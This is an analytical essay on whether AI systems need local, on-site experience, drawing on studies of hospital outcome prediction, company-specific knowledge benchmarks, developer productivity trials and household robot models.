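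Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The researchers also had to estimate GPT-4o's probabilities by sampling its answers, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat, and they were testing their own model against its competitors.

More recent tests had similar results. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), untuned language models fell far below every trained model on deaths, long stays and readmissions, and asking them to reason step by step made their rankings worse. *MedJev* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 0.711 on deaths and 0.501 on readmissions. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), another fairly small model, Mistral-7B, scored between 0.528 and 0.627 without training. Results from small models can't show how well the largest current ones would do. A fairer test of Amodei's position would give a current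 model a few hundred of the hospital's past cases in its prompt, with their outcomes, and measure how much of the gap closes.

### From New York to Boston

Narayanan and Cotra ultimately disagreed about whether lessons learned at one site carry over to others, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues measured this. They tested Lang1 on readmissions at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, using a public set of intensive care records. Fine-tuning on the Boston hospital's cases gave an AUROC only 0.012 higher than fine-tuning on NYU's.

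For Llama, NYU's cases worked better than Boston's, by 0.025. The team attributes this to NYU having many more cases with known outcomes. When they cut NYU's set down to the size of Boston's, the two gave similar results. A large set of cases from another hospital can therefore be at least as useful as a smaller local set.

This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, but it concerns only discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients by risk. In the Boston records, 6% of patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 11% at NYU in early 2022. A model that had learned NYU's rate would probably overstate the risk for most Boston patients, perhaps nearly doubling it, while still ranking them well. A hospital could use it immediately to choose the 50 riskiest patients to call each week, but would have to correct the risks before using it to call everyone with a risk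 above 20%.

### Records pooled from hundreds of hospitals

A model trained on records from hundreds of hospital systems might transfer even better than one trained on many cases from a single system. Epic's Cosmos database holds de-identified records of more than 300 million patients. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to one billion parameters on Cosmos records from 118 million patients. At the time, 310 health systems contributed to the database.

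These models learn to predict the next event in a patient's history from the events before it. An event can be a diagnosis, a prescription, a test result or the passage of six months. To estimate the risk of an outcome, the model simulates many possible futures for the patient and counts how many include that outcome. If the patient dies within 30 days in 12 out of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 20%.

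On 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models the researchers trained separately for each task. It did worse at predicting heart attacks, strokes and other complications in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 4.3 billion parameters and adds data on children and recorded deaths. This version scored 0.799 on adult readmissions, compared with 0.719 for a model trained specifically for that task. NYUTron also scored 0.799 on later patients, although the patients and the rules for counting readmissions differed.

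Epic's models predict outcomes without any fine-tuning, but this probably doesn't contradict the Lang1 result, because their pretraining data already includes those outcomes. A readmission is one of the events in each patient's sequence, so the models are trained to predict readmissions throughout pretraining. Their forecasts are zero-shot only in the sense that nobody trained them on readmissions as a separate task. Fine-tuning was unnecessary because they had already learned from the records of an enormous number of patients whom hospitals had treated and who did or didn't come back.

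It is less clear whether such a model would work at a hospital outside the pool. The researchers divided the data by patient, training on 172 million people and keeping 19 million for testing. The test patients were new to the model, but most of them probably went to hospitals that also treated people in the training set. Their records also cover the same period as the training data, and NYUTron's score fell by 0.04 when it was tested on later patients instead of patients from its training period.

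Pooling can also hide calibration errors. Suppose half the hospitals readmit 8% of a certain kind of patient and the other half readmit 14%, because they have different rules about whom to admit. A model that can't tell the hospitals apart will give all these patients an 11% risk, which is correct on average across the pool but wrong at every hospital. The same problem arose with the two hospitals that had different warning thresholds, but here the model may be able to infer the kind of hospital from how doctors treated the patient before, which is recorded in the patient's history.

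A test could settle the matter by leaving whole hospitals out of the training data and reporting discrimination and calibration separately for each of those hospitals. Nagarathnam and colleagues themselves call for studies in settings the model hasn't seen, and for validation and calibration at each site before routine clinical use.

Epic's customers may seldom test whether a pretrained model can work without local data. Epic makes Cosmos data, and the applications built on it, available only to health systems that contribute their own records. A hospital that uses a model built on Cosmos will therefore usually have supplied some local data already, even if its staff never fine-tune it.

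On this evidence, training on data from more sites reduces the need for local data but doesn't remove it. Hospitals still need local data mostly to check the model, which takes far fewer cases than training it. Suppose a model predicts that 11% of a hospital's patients will be readmitted, and the hospital wants to know the true rate to within two percentage points. It needs the outcomes of about 940 discharges. A system as large as NYU Langone discharges that many patients in four days, then has to wait 30 days to learn who was readmitted. Rarer outcomes take longer to check, because a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis has to follow 5,000 patients to collect 100 cases. NYUTron's accuracy also fluctuated from month to month, so one check at installation won't be enough.

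## Knowledge that exists only inside one organization

Hospitals record deaths and readmissions, so they can adjust a prediction tool to their own patients. Companies have patchier records of what their employees learn about the company, and sometimes have none.

A wholesaler that sells furniture to hotels might have a written policy that allows refunds for 30 days. The clerk who has handled refunds for six years also knows that one hotel chain gets 60 days, because a sales director promised it after a botched delivery. She asks for photographs before paying, a habit she picked up after a fraud and never wrote down. She knows that the finance director signs large refunds but his deputy decides whether to grant them. She knows what the wholesaler pays its suppliers, which is a trade secret, and therefore which returns are worth shipping back. She knows that the chain's buyer wants bad news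 by email, never by phone.

No public data contains any of this, so a model could read the whole web and still get the chain's refund wrong. But some of the clerk's facts are easier to obtain than others. The supplier prices are in a database, so the company only has to grant access. The 60-day promise is in an old email that nobody would think to search for. Anyone in the office could explain the deputy's role, but it isn't in any file.

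The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of such knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else because they know "the particular circumstances of time and place". A manager may know of a machine that stands idle half the day, or of surplus stock that could cover a missed delivery. Hayek argued that central planners would need this knowledge but could not get it from statistics, which average away the details that matter, and that those details keep changing. He concluded that decisions should be left to people who know the circumstances, who can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

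Hayek's argument counts against pretraining as a source of local knowledge, because a training run uses data collected centrally up to a cutoff date. It counts much less against a model that a company connects to its own systems, since that model can read this morning's stock list. Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei disagree about whether such a model can learn enough from those systems.

### Macrophages and codebases

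Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

Patel doesn't deny this, but he objects that the classifier would have to suit the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist has many other small tasks, each of which would need its own training pipeline. Suppose the slides take her two hours a week, and an engineer needs 80 hours to collect labelled images, train a classifier and install it. The laboratory would need 40 weeks to recover the time, and the engineer could have to start again if it adopted a new stain. Coding agents have probably reduced the engineer's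 hours since Patel wrote, but the biologist still has to label the images.

A person would learn the task from a few examples and a colleague's comments. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) gives models a similar problem, inferring a local rule from teaching images and applying it to a new case. On a related benchmark, *CLBench-V*, the best of six models scored 0.2847 overall. The two top performers it names, InternVL3.5-30B and Qwen3.5-Plus, are weaker than the best models now available, so the result may understate what current models can do.

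Amodei's best counterexample is programming. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model lacks knowledge of the codebase or a year's experience at the company. A new engineer might take six months to understand the company's code, but the model starts work once it has read the code into its context.

Patel replied that code is unusual because it gives programmers an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have learned on the job, context can replace that learning wherever such material exists.

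Amodei and Patel are partly addressing different questions, since Amodei's point is about what a model can do with a written record and Patel's is about how many jobs have one. Even for code, the record often omits why the programmers built it that way, what they tried and abandoned, and what a particular reviewer will reject.

### Developers in code they knew well

Patel also cited a trial that seemed to contradict Amodei's account of programming. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

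In METR's study, developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20%. METR thought one likely reason was that the AI lacked the developers' knowledge of unwritten requirements in their projects. They had to check and correct its code, and they were already fast without it. A newcomer to the same project might well have saved time.

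Amodei answered that the benefit was unambiguous inside Anthropic, because the company was under too much commercial pressure to keep using tools that slowed it down. He estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The developers in METR's study had also felt sure they were faster, so his impression is weak evidence without a measurement.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less, which could easily be chance. METR considered this weak evidence because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. Both problems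 probably made the estimates of AI's benefit too low.

If the change among the returning developers is real, it supports Amodei. The developers still knew their projects, and the AI had not spent the year working on them, so better general models and tools would have made up for some of the missing local knowledge. But the companies had improved those tools partly by watching how programmers used them, so deployment experience still contributed, though not from these projects.

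### An assistant trained on the company's own conversations

Customer support also leaves a written record, because software can store every chat. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied what happened when a large company that sold business software to small firms used this record. An AI assistant followed each text chat between an agent and a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore.

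The assistant's developers fine-tuned a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the company's past conversations with customers. The training data included whether each conversation solved the customer's problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was one of the company's best. The model could therefore learn what the best agents did differently, even if none of them could have explained it.

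The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Their data covered 5,172 agents. On average, those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled gained around 30%. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as one with more than six months' experience without it.

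New agents thus skipped at least four months of learning on the job. Even during outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than before they got it. But the assistant could save new agents that time only because other employees had spent years talking to the company's customers. It spread local knowledge that the company already had, which would also explain why the veterans gained so little.

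The study doesn't show how a general model would have done without the conversations. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, which could read the product manual and a few hundred chats in their context and might not need fine-tuning, but they would still need the chats. When the company releases a new version of its software, the archive has no answers to the new problems customers will have until an agent works them out.

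### Learning new rules from supplied documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can learn local rules from context. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that require this knowledge. The prompt contains everything a model needs. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

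One set of documents describes the software for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous material by drone in gusty wind, and tells the model to use a particular command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But the safe procedure it offered left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not specify the drone or destination. The response met two of the four requirements.

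The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did best where the documents stated the rules, as in legal and technical regulations, where GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. They did worst when they had to infer a pattern from data or reason inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. The clerk learned in both ways, by reading the refund policy and by working out for herself what annoys the hotel chain's buyer.

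Scores were also lower on longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved over 20 percentage points fewer tasks with inputs above 120,000 tokens than with those below 15,000, though the tasks with longer documents may simply have been harder. Amodei told Patel that such losses can arise when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones, and that fixing this is an engineering problem. But a model that has to read a company's files instead of spending six months on the job will need very long contexts, where these models were weakest.

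The low scores partly reflect strict marking, because an answer must meet every requirement, about 17 per task, to count as solved. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements. In 281 tasks it missed only one requirement, and three-quarters of those misses concerned local rules, such as a required format, a prescribed label or a special case, rather than facts. In one of their examples, an event log skips a number and the manual requires a specific warning label, so a model that notices the gap but leaves out the label fails the task.

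About 77% of these local rules couldn't be inferred from the user's request, but nearly all of them were somewhere in the documents. Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model list the rules before it answered, then check its draft against the list and fix it. The list covered 94% of the rules that the graders would check, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 22.6% to 28.1%. When the researchers gave the model a list from a different task, it did worse than with no list.

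GPT-5.1 could usually find the house rules when told to look for them, but it did not reliably follow them. This is encouraging for Amodei because following a list of rules is a general skill, which developers can train without access to any particular workplace.

The exact percentages also depend on the grader. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and found that two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time. When *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 instead, the five models it tested passed between 1.7% and 6.6% of tasks. With 17 requirements per task, even a grader that wrongly rejects only one requirement in 20 will fail more than half of all perfect answers. A human newcomer would probably fail many of these tasks too.

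Office records are also much messier than a manual. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same company and university as the original benchmark, uses group chats and fragmentary personal records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks, and the average was 13.8%. An inbox containing a forgotten promise to a hotel chain is probably closer to these records than to a drone manual.

Dou and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the leading models have improved considerably since. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that once frontier AI works out the mechanics of an unfamiliar game-like environment, it generally needs about as many actions as a person does. This is strong evidence that models can learn new rules, but a game gives feedback after every move. If the wholesaler's model refuses the hotel chain a refund on day 45, the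 buyer may say nothing and order from someone else next year.

### Why GDPval doesn't measure a first week at work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that models no longer need to learn on the job. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and might involve producing a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

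In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The headline figure was 70.9% by December 2025, when *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examined the benchmark. Later models have probably done better. These results are impressive because the professionals had years of practice in those occupations and the models had none.

But each task comes with a precise request and up to 38 reference files. Someone who knew the job had already decided what needed doing and picked out the relevant documents. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what to do and what to consult often takes effort in real life, and report that models did worse when given less context. They also excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, which make up most of a new employee's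 first week.

A GDPval task for the refund clerk might be to calculate what the wholesaler owes the hotel chain, with the invoices, the policy and the 60-day email attached. A current model would very likely get this right. In the actual job, the clerk would get only a one-line complaint from the buyer and would have to know that the email exists.

The Remote Labor Index (2025), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 paid freelance projects, gives a much lower figure. At its launch in October, the best agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Today's leading models were all released later, so the figure is weak evidence of what they can do.

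The difference between the two benchmarks can't simply be attributed to missing local knowledge, because the freelance projects also came with a brief and the necessary files. These projects include animation, architecture and video production, and many of the failures were failures of skill, such as corrupt files, unfinished work or poor quality. To measure the value of local knowledge, a researcher would have to give a model and an experienced outsider the same vague request, untidy files and colleagues to question, and then compare them with someone who already worked at the organization.

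### What companies use instead of experience

Retrieval, which searches the company's files for each request, is the simplest substitute. At the wholesaler, it would find the refund policy immediately, but it would find the 60-day promise only if it connected a refund request with an old email about a delivery. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of searching, reorganizing and checking on CL-bench, and none beat giving GPT-5.1 all the documents by more than one percentage point. They think this is because search finds passages that resemble the question, and a rule about how to record the answer often doesn't resemble it.

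Even with retrieval, the company also has to decide which of its three refund policies is in force and which files the model may read. Someone has to ask the clerk about the photographs and the deputy, preferably before she retires. A model could interview her if she has time and is willing to help train a model that could replace her.

An agent can also keep a memory file of notes that it writes in one session and reads in the next. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier ones, according to Vellum, an AI software vendor. This is a simple form of continual learning, although the model's weights don't change. If the clerk corrects the agent about the hotel chain once, the agent can write the correction down and get the next refund right.

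Most benchmarks don't measure this because, as Snorkel AI points out, they treat each task as if the previous ones had never happened. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a top score of 81.8, compared with 50.7 to 66.1 for five dedicated memory methods using the same model. The model made a large difference. In another coding agent, OpenCode, Opus 5 scored 74.5 and the much weaker GPT-5 Mini scored 34.0. Better general training thus seems to make models better at learning on site, roughly as Ajeya Cotra expected.

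Models have improved with practice, but only to a limited extent so far. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Opus 5 completed 42.2% of the work on its first trial and 47.7% on its second. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2%, but it used more than twice as many tokens the second time, so some of its gain may have come from the extra tokens rather than from practice.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, let agents work for 12 hours on each of 134 real-world tasks. Their average score after t hours closely followed the curve

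S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling, and β controls how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted ceiling was 55%, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. This puts its score at about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve, so it made most of its gains within the first working day. If the curve continued to hold, another twelve hours would add only about two points, and more time of the same kind would never raise the score above 55%.

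An agent at a company may depend on people for the rest. It can record only what it observes or what somebody tells it, and it never hears from buyers who go elsewhere without saying so. It can also record the wrong lesson. If the sales director's promise covered only one of the chain's hotels, an agent that wrote "this chain gets 60 days" in its notes will repeat the mistake until someone reads and corrects them.

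Fine-tuning on company data suits work that produces thousands of similar cases with known results, such as customer support. The wholesaler might have recorded only 40 exceptions ever, which are too few to train on but fit easily in a prompt. A fine-tuned model also learns the company's practices as they were when the company collected the data. If the refund period changes to 45 days, the company has to retrain the model or rely on the prompt to override what the model learned. Managers also have to decide which past cases are worth imitating, because the archive includes bad decisions too.

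Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would release a first version within a year, and that human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. That seems right for general consulting skills, but the millionth consultant would still have to learn the client's own affairs from scratch, as the first one did.

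AI companies also send their own engineers to work inside client firms, as OpenAI did with John Deere. Many of the problems these engineers deal with come from the client's organization rather than the model's limitations. Amodei told Patel that a large customer has to get approval from its lawyers and security staff, change permissions, rewrite old software that blocks the new tool, and explain the purchase to several layers of management. He said a model could do some of this, but only if someone tells it to.

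An engineer who spends three months at the wholesaler will find out about the deputy and the photographs much as a new clerk would, by asking questions and watching refunds go wrong. She can put what she learns into the model's instructions, so that every later copy of the model has it from the start. When she leaves, the wholesaler's staff have to keep those instructions up to date. She can take some general lessons to her next client, such as checking early who really approves payments, but she has to leave the supplier prices behind, and the next client will have made different promises to different customers.

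## Robots and driving systems in places they were not trained in

General training seems unlikely to supply physical skill. The joint movements a robot needs to pick up a crumpled shirt are not written in a file, as a wholesaler's refund policy might be, and the web contains few recordings of them. Robots also have to work in homes and on streets that differ from those in their training data.

### From a picture to a movement

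Many robotics developers now start with a model that can already interpret images and text. They train it further to create a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The first well-known example was Google DeepMind's RT-2, in 2023. It could apply some of what it had learned from the web to objects that were not in its robot data. Google has since developed a line of these models called Gemini Robotics.

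Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, makes a series of robot-control models named after the Greek letter π. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. The model starts with weights from an image-and-text model trained on web data. It then trains on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, learning to predict the operator's next movements from what the robot's cameras saw.

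When somebody tells the finished robot to clean a bedroom, it goes through these steps.

1. Cameras photograph the room, and the robot measures the positions of its own joints.
2. The model takes in the images, the joint positions and the instruction, and writes down the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, works out the movements for that step. It starts from random numbers and refines them ten times, until they describe about one second of movement as 50 sets of targets for the arms, grippers, wheels and torso.
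4. Simple motor controllers move the robot towards the targets, and the model looks at the room again.

The model's task therefore splits into two parts:

π(s, a | o, g) = π(s | o, g) × π(a | o, s)

Here o is what the robot observes, g is the general instruction, s is the next step in words, and a is the movements. The first factor on the right is the probability of choosing a particular step, and the second is the probability of making particular movements to carry it out. Web data can help a great deal with choosing the step, because the web has many pictures of tidy bedrooms. The robot has to learn the movements mostly from robot data, because a photograph of a made bed doesn't show how someone moved their arms to make it.

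### Cleaning up in strangers' homes

Black and colleagues tested robots with two arms on a wheeled base. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions or questions. The second phase concentrated on household work and added examples in which people talked the robot through chores one step at a time.

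The researchers then took the robots to three real homes that weren't in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, put items in a drawer and put clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Black and colleagues report that the model consistently succeeded in each home. The chores were in the training data, so this was a test of new places rather than new tasks. The scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that picked up all four dishes but got only two into the sink would score six points out of eight.

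To find out how much the number of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, holding the amount of that data constant. In tests in mock homes, scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. But when they left out the data from other robots and the web, performance fell sharply, even for a version trained in the test homes.

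This is strong evidence for the weak version of the claim. For these chores, data from the test kitchen mattered less than broad data from elsewhere. At NYU, by contrast, a model did better at each hospital after fine-tuning on that hospital's own patients. One likely reason is that the right action varies less between homes than between hospitals, since a dirty plate belongs in the sink almost everywhere. The tests also left out much of what varies between households. A robot could get full marks for putting the scissors in a drawer and closing it, even if the owner kept scissors elsewhere.

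In another test, the robot had to move whichever of five objects a person named. Some tests used kinds of object that were in the robot data, such as cups and tongs, and one used kinds that weren't, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates after the researchers removed one source of data at a time.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
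|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed robot arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the familiar objects went into either a drawer or a sink and the unfamiliar ones only into a drawer. Comparisons within each column show that web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but a large one for unfamiliar objects, which fits the idea that it mainly supplies knowledge of what things are. Data from other robots mattered for both kinds of object, and more than web data did.

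The table understates how much web data contributes, because even the version "without web data" started from a model that had already learned from the web. That version left out only the additional web examples normally mixed in with the robot data.

Black and colleagues also tried replacing the part of π0.5 that chooses the next step. GPT-4, given a description of the task and a list of common steps, did worst of the planners tested. π0.5's own planner did best, beating even a human expert who chose the steps. Black and colleagues suggest that it had learned strategies that help the movement part succeed. GPT-4 probably had as much knowledge of housework as π0.5, but it had not been trained on what this particular robot was good at. Current general models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might do better, but they would also have to learn what the robot can do.

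π0.5 still made mistakes that a person wouldn't. Some drawers had handles it couldn't manage, and sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. In some trials it opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

### When somebody moves the camera

Physical Intelligence chose and ran these tests itself. Other researchers often test such models in simulation, where they can change one condition at a time. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the best models now succeed at more than 98% of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks but changes the conditions in seven ways. Some of the changes are purely visual, such as different lighting, while others affect the viewpoint, the scene or the meaning of the instruction (*LoopVLA*, 2026).

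The table compares the success rates of OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, with those of a later version called OpenVLA-OFT and a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
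| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the image | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

Moving the camera made OpenVLA almost useless, and an owner could easily knock a camera out of place without realising that it mattered. A model trained with a camera in one place may have learned to connect positions in the image directly with movements, but when the camera moves, the same position in the image corresponds to a different place on the table. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reduces this problem by describing each movement relative to the current scene instead of a fixed frame.

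The scores for reworded instructions may be misleading. If a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, a model can learn to ignore the instruction and copy that behaviour. It would then do well on reworded instructions and fail only when someone asked for a different task.

Newer models hold up better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks π0.5 first of 14 models on LIBERO-Plus, with an overall success rate of 84.6%. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for its model, and 96.2% when only the robot's starting position changed. Changes in viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult. *ΔWAM*'s model succeeded 98.2% of the time on the original tasks, so its failure rate rose nearly sevenfold on LIBERO-Plus, from under 2% to about 12%.

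It is less clear that broader training produced these gains. The model in *ΔWAM* got its result without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several of its competitors had. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares two models of similar size and design, each with an image-and-text model that stays fixed during robot training. One scored 18.3 points higher, which the researchers attribute to how information passes from the image-and-text model to the part that controls movement. Developers may therefore be able to fix some of the brittleness through engineering in the laboratory, without years of use in homes.

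A simulator contains only the changes its designers thought of, so testing still requires real robots. In Atreya, Pertsch and Lee's *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven general-purpose models in more than 600 paired trials. The evaluators all used the same type of robot but chose their own tasks and surroundings. Atreya and colleagues found that this method ranked the models more accurately than a conventional test at one site.

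This arrangement makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. It isn't entirely independent of the companies, since Karl Pertsch also worked on π0.5. A ranking from paired trials also doesn't show a buyer how reliable a robot is, because the best of seven models could win most of its comparisons and still fail half the time.

### What practice added

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported training a robot model through practice on specific jobs, including folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The company fine-tuned it on further demonstrations of each job, then let it try the job and learn from the results.

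Each round of practice worked as follows.

1. The robot attempted the job many times, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learned to look at any moment of an attempt and predict how many steps remained until success.
3. The researchers used these predictions to label each action as good or bad, and they labelled all the experts' corrections as good.
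4. The controller trained on everything, including the failures, with the labels attached. In use, it received the label for a good action and produced the kind of movement that went with it.

The labels depend on a quantity called the advantage, which compares the progress the robot made with the progress the second network expected:

advantage = steps expected at the start − steps taken − steps still expected afterwards

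Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. After the robot works for 50 steps, the network predicts 900 more. The advantage is 1,000 − 50 − 900 = 50, because the robot has saved 50 steps. If it had fumbled the sleeve and the network still predicted 1,000, the advantage would be −50. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold count as good, so the method rewards speed as well as success.

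On the two hardest jobs, espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate reached about 90% or more on every job except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are the company's own measurements.

Most of the increase in successes per hour probably came from speed. A robot that cut its failure rate from 20% to 10% would get only an eighth more successes from the same number of attempts. To double its successes per hour, it would also have to make almost 80% more attempts.

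Pretraining had evidently not given the model experience of its own mistakes or information about how fast this robot could safely work. An expert who demonstrates how to fold a shirt rarely gets into the tangles that a robot does, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to get out of them. A person steering the robot by remote control is often slower than the robot needs to be, and a model that only imitates people will copy their pace.

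For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds of practice, without expert corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. Each round took less than 17 hours of robot time, because attempts were limited to 200 seconds. Boxes needed more practice, with 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with expert help. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

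Practice could also correct a specific recurring error. In a strictly scored test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

People still had to do a lot of work marking the results, correcting mistakes and resetting everything between attempts. A café could perhaps spare somebody to do this for a week, but would probably prefer to buy a robot that had already practised elsewhere.

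### Practice passed on to the next model

Physical Intelligence tried roughly this next. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a single general model on data that included earlier models' attempts from practice and tests. Many of these attempts were slow or unsuccessful, so the researchers labelled them for speed, quality and mistakes. When running the model, they ask it for fast, highest-quality work with no mistakes.

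Without fine-tuning for any one job, π0.7 matched the specialist models on espresso, laundry and boxes, and was faster on varied laundry and boxes. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without the recordings of earlier models at work, it did worse on all of these jobs. A café that buys π0.7 may not need to let it practise, but the model works well from the first day partly because it learned from earlier robots' practice. This supports the weak version of the claim, since practice on one robot benefited a later model, but it is much weaker evidence that developers could have skipped the practice.

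Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, with instructions of three to six steps. It followed them much better than the company's earlier models did. It was also much better than those models at putting rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin when told to, although the training data showed robots doing the opposite. The company puts its success rate at 60% to 80% on tasks it wasn't trained on, compared with more than 90% on many of the tasks it was.

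One new task was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot completed only part of the task when given only the instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the spoken instructions from several of these sessions to fine-tune the part of the model that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the job without help. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements by remote control, and a household could probably manage this kind of teaching.

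It's debatable how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It described these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is very close to putting in a sweet potato. The company concedes that with so much data it can't easily tell how new a task is, and argues that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces. The distinction may not matter to a buyer, but it matters for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance that appears in nobody's recordings.

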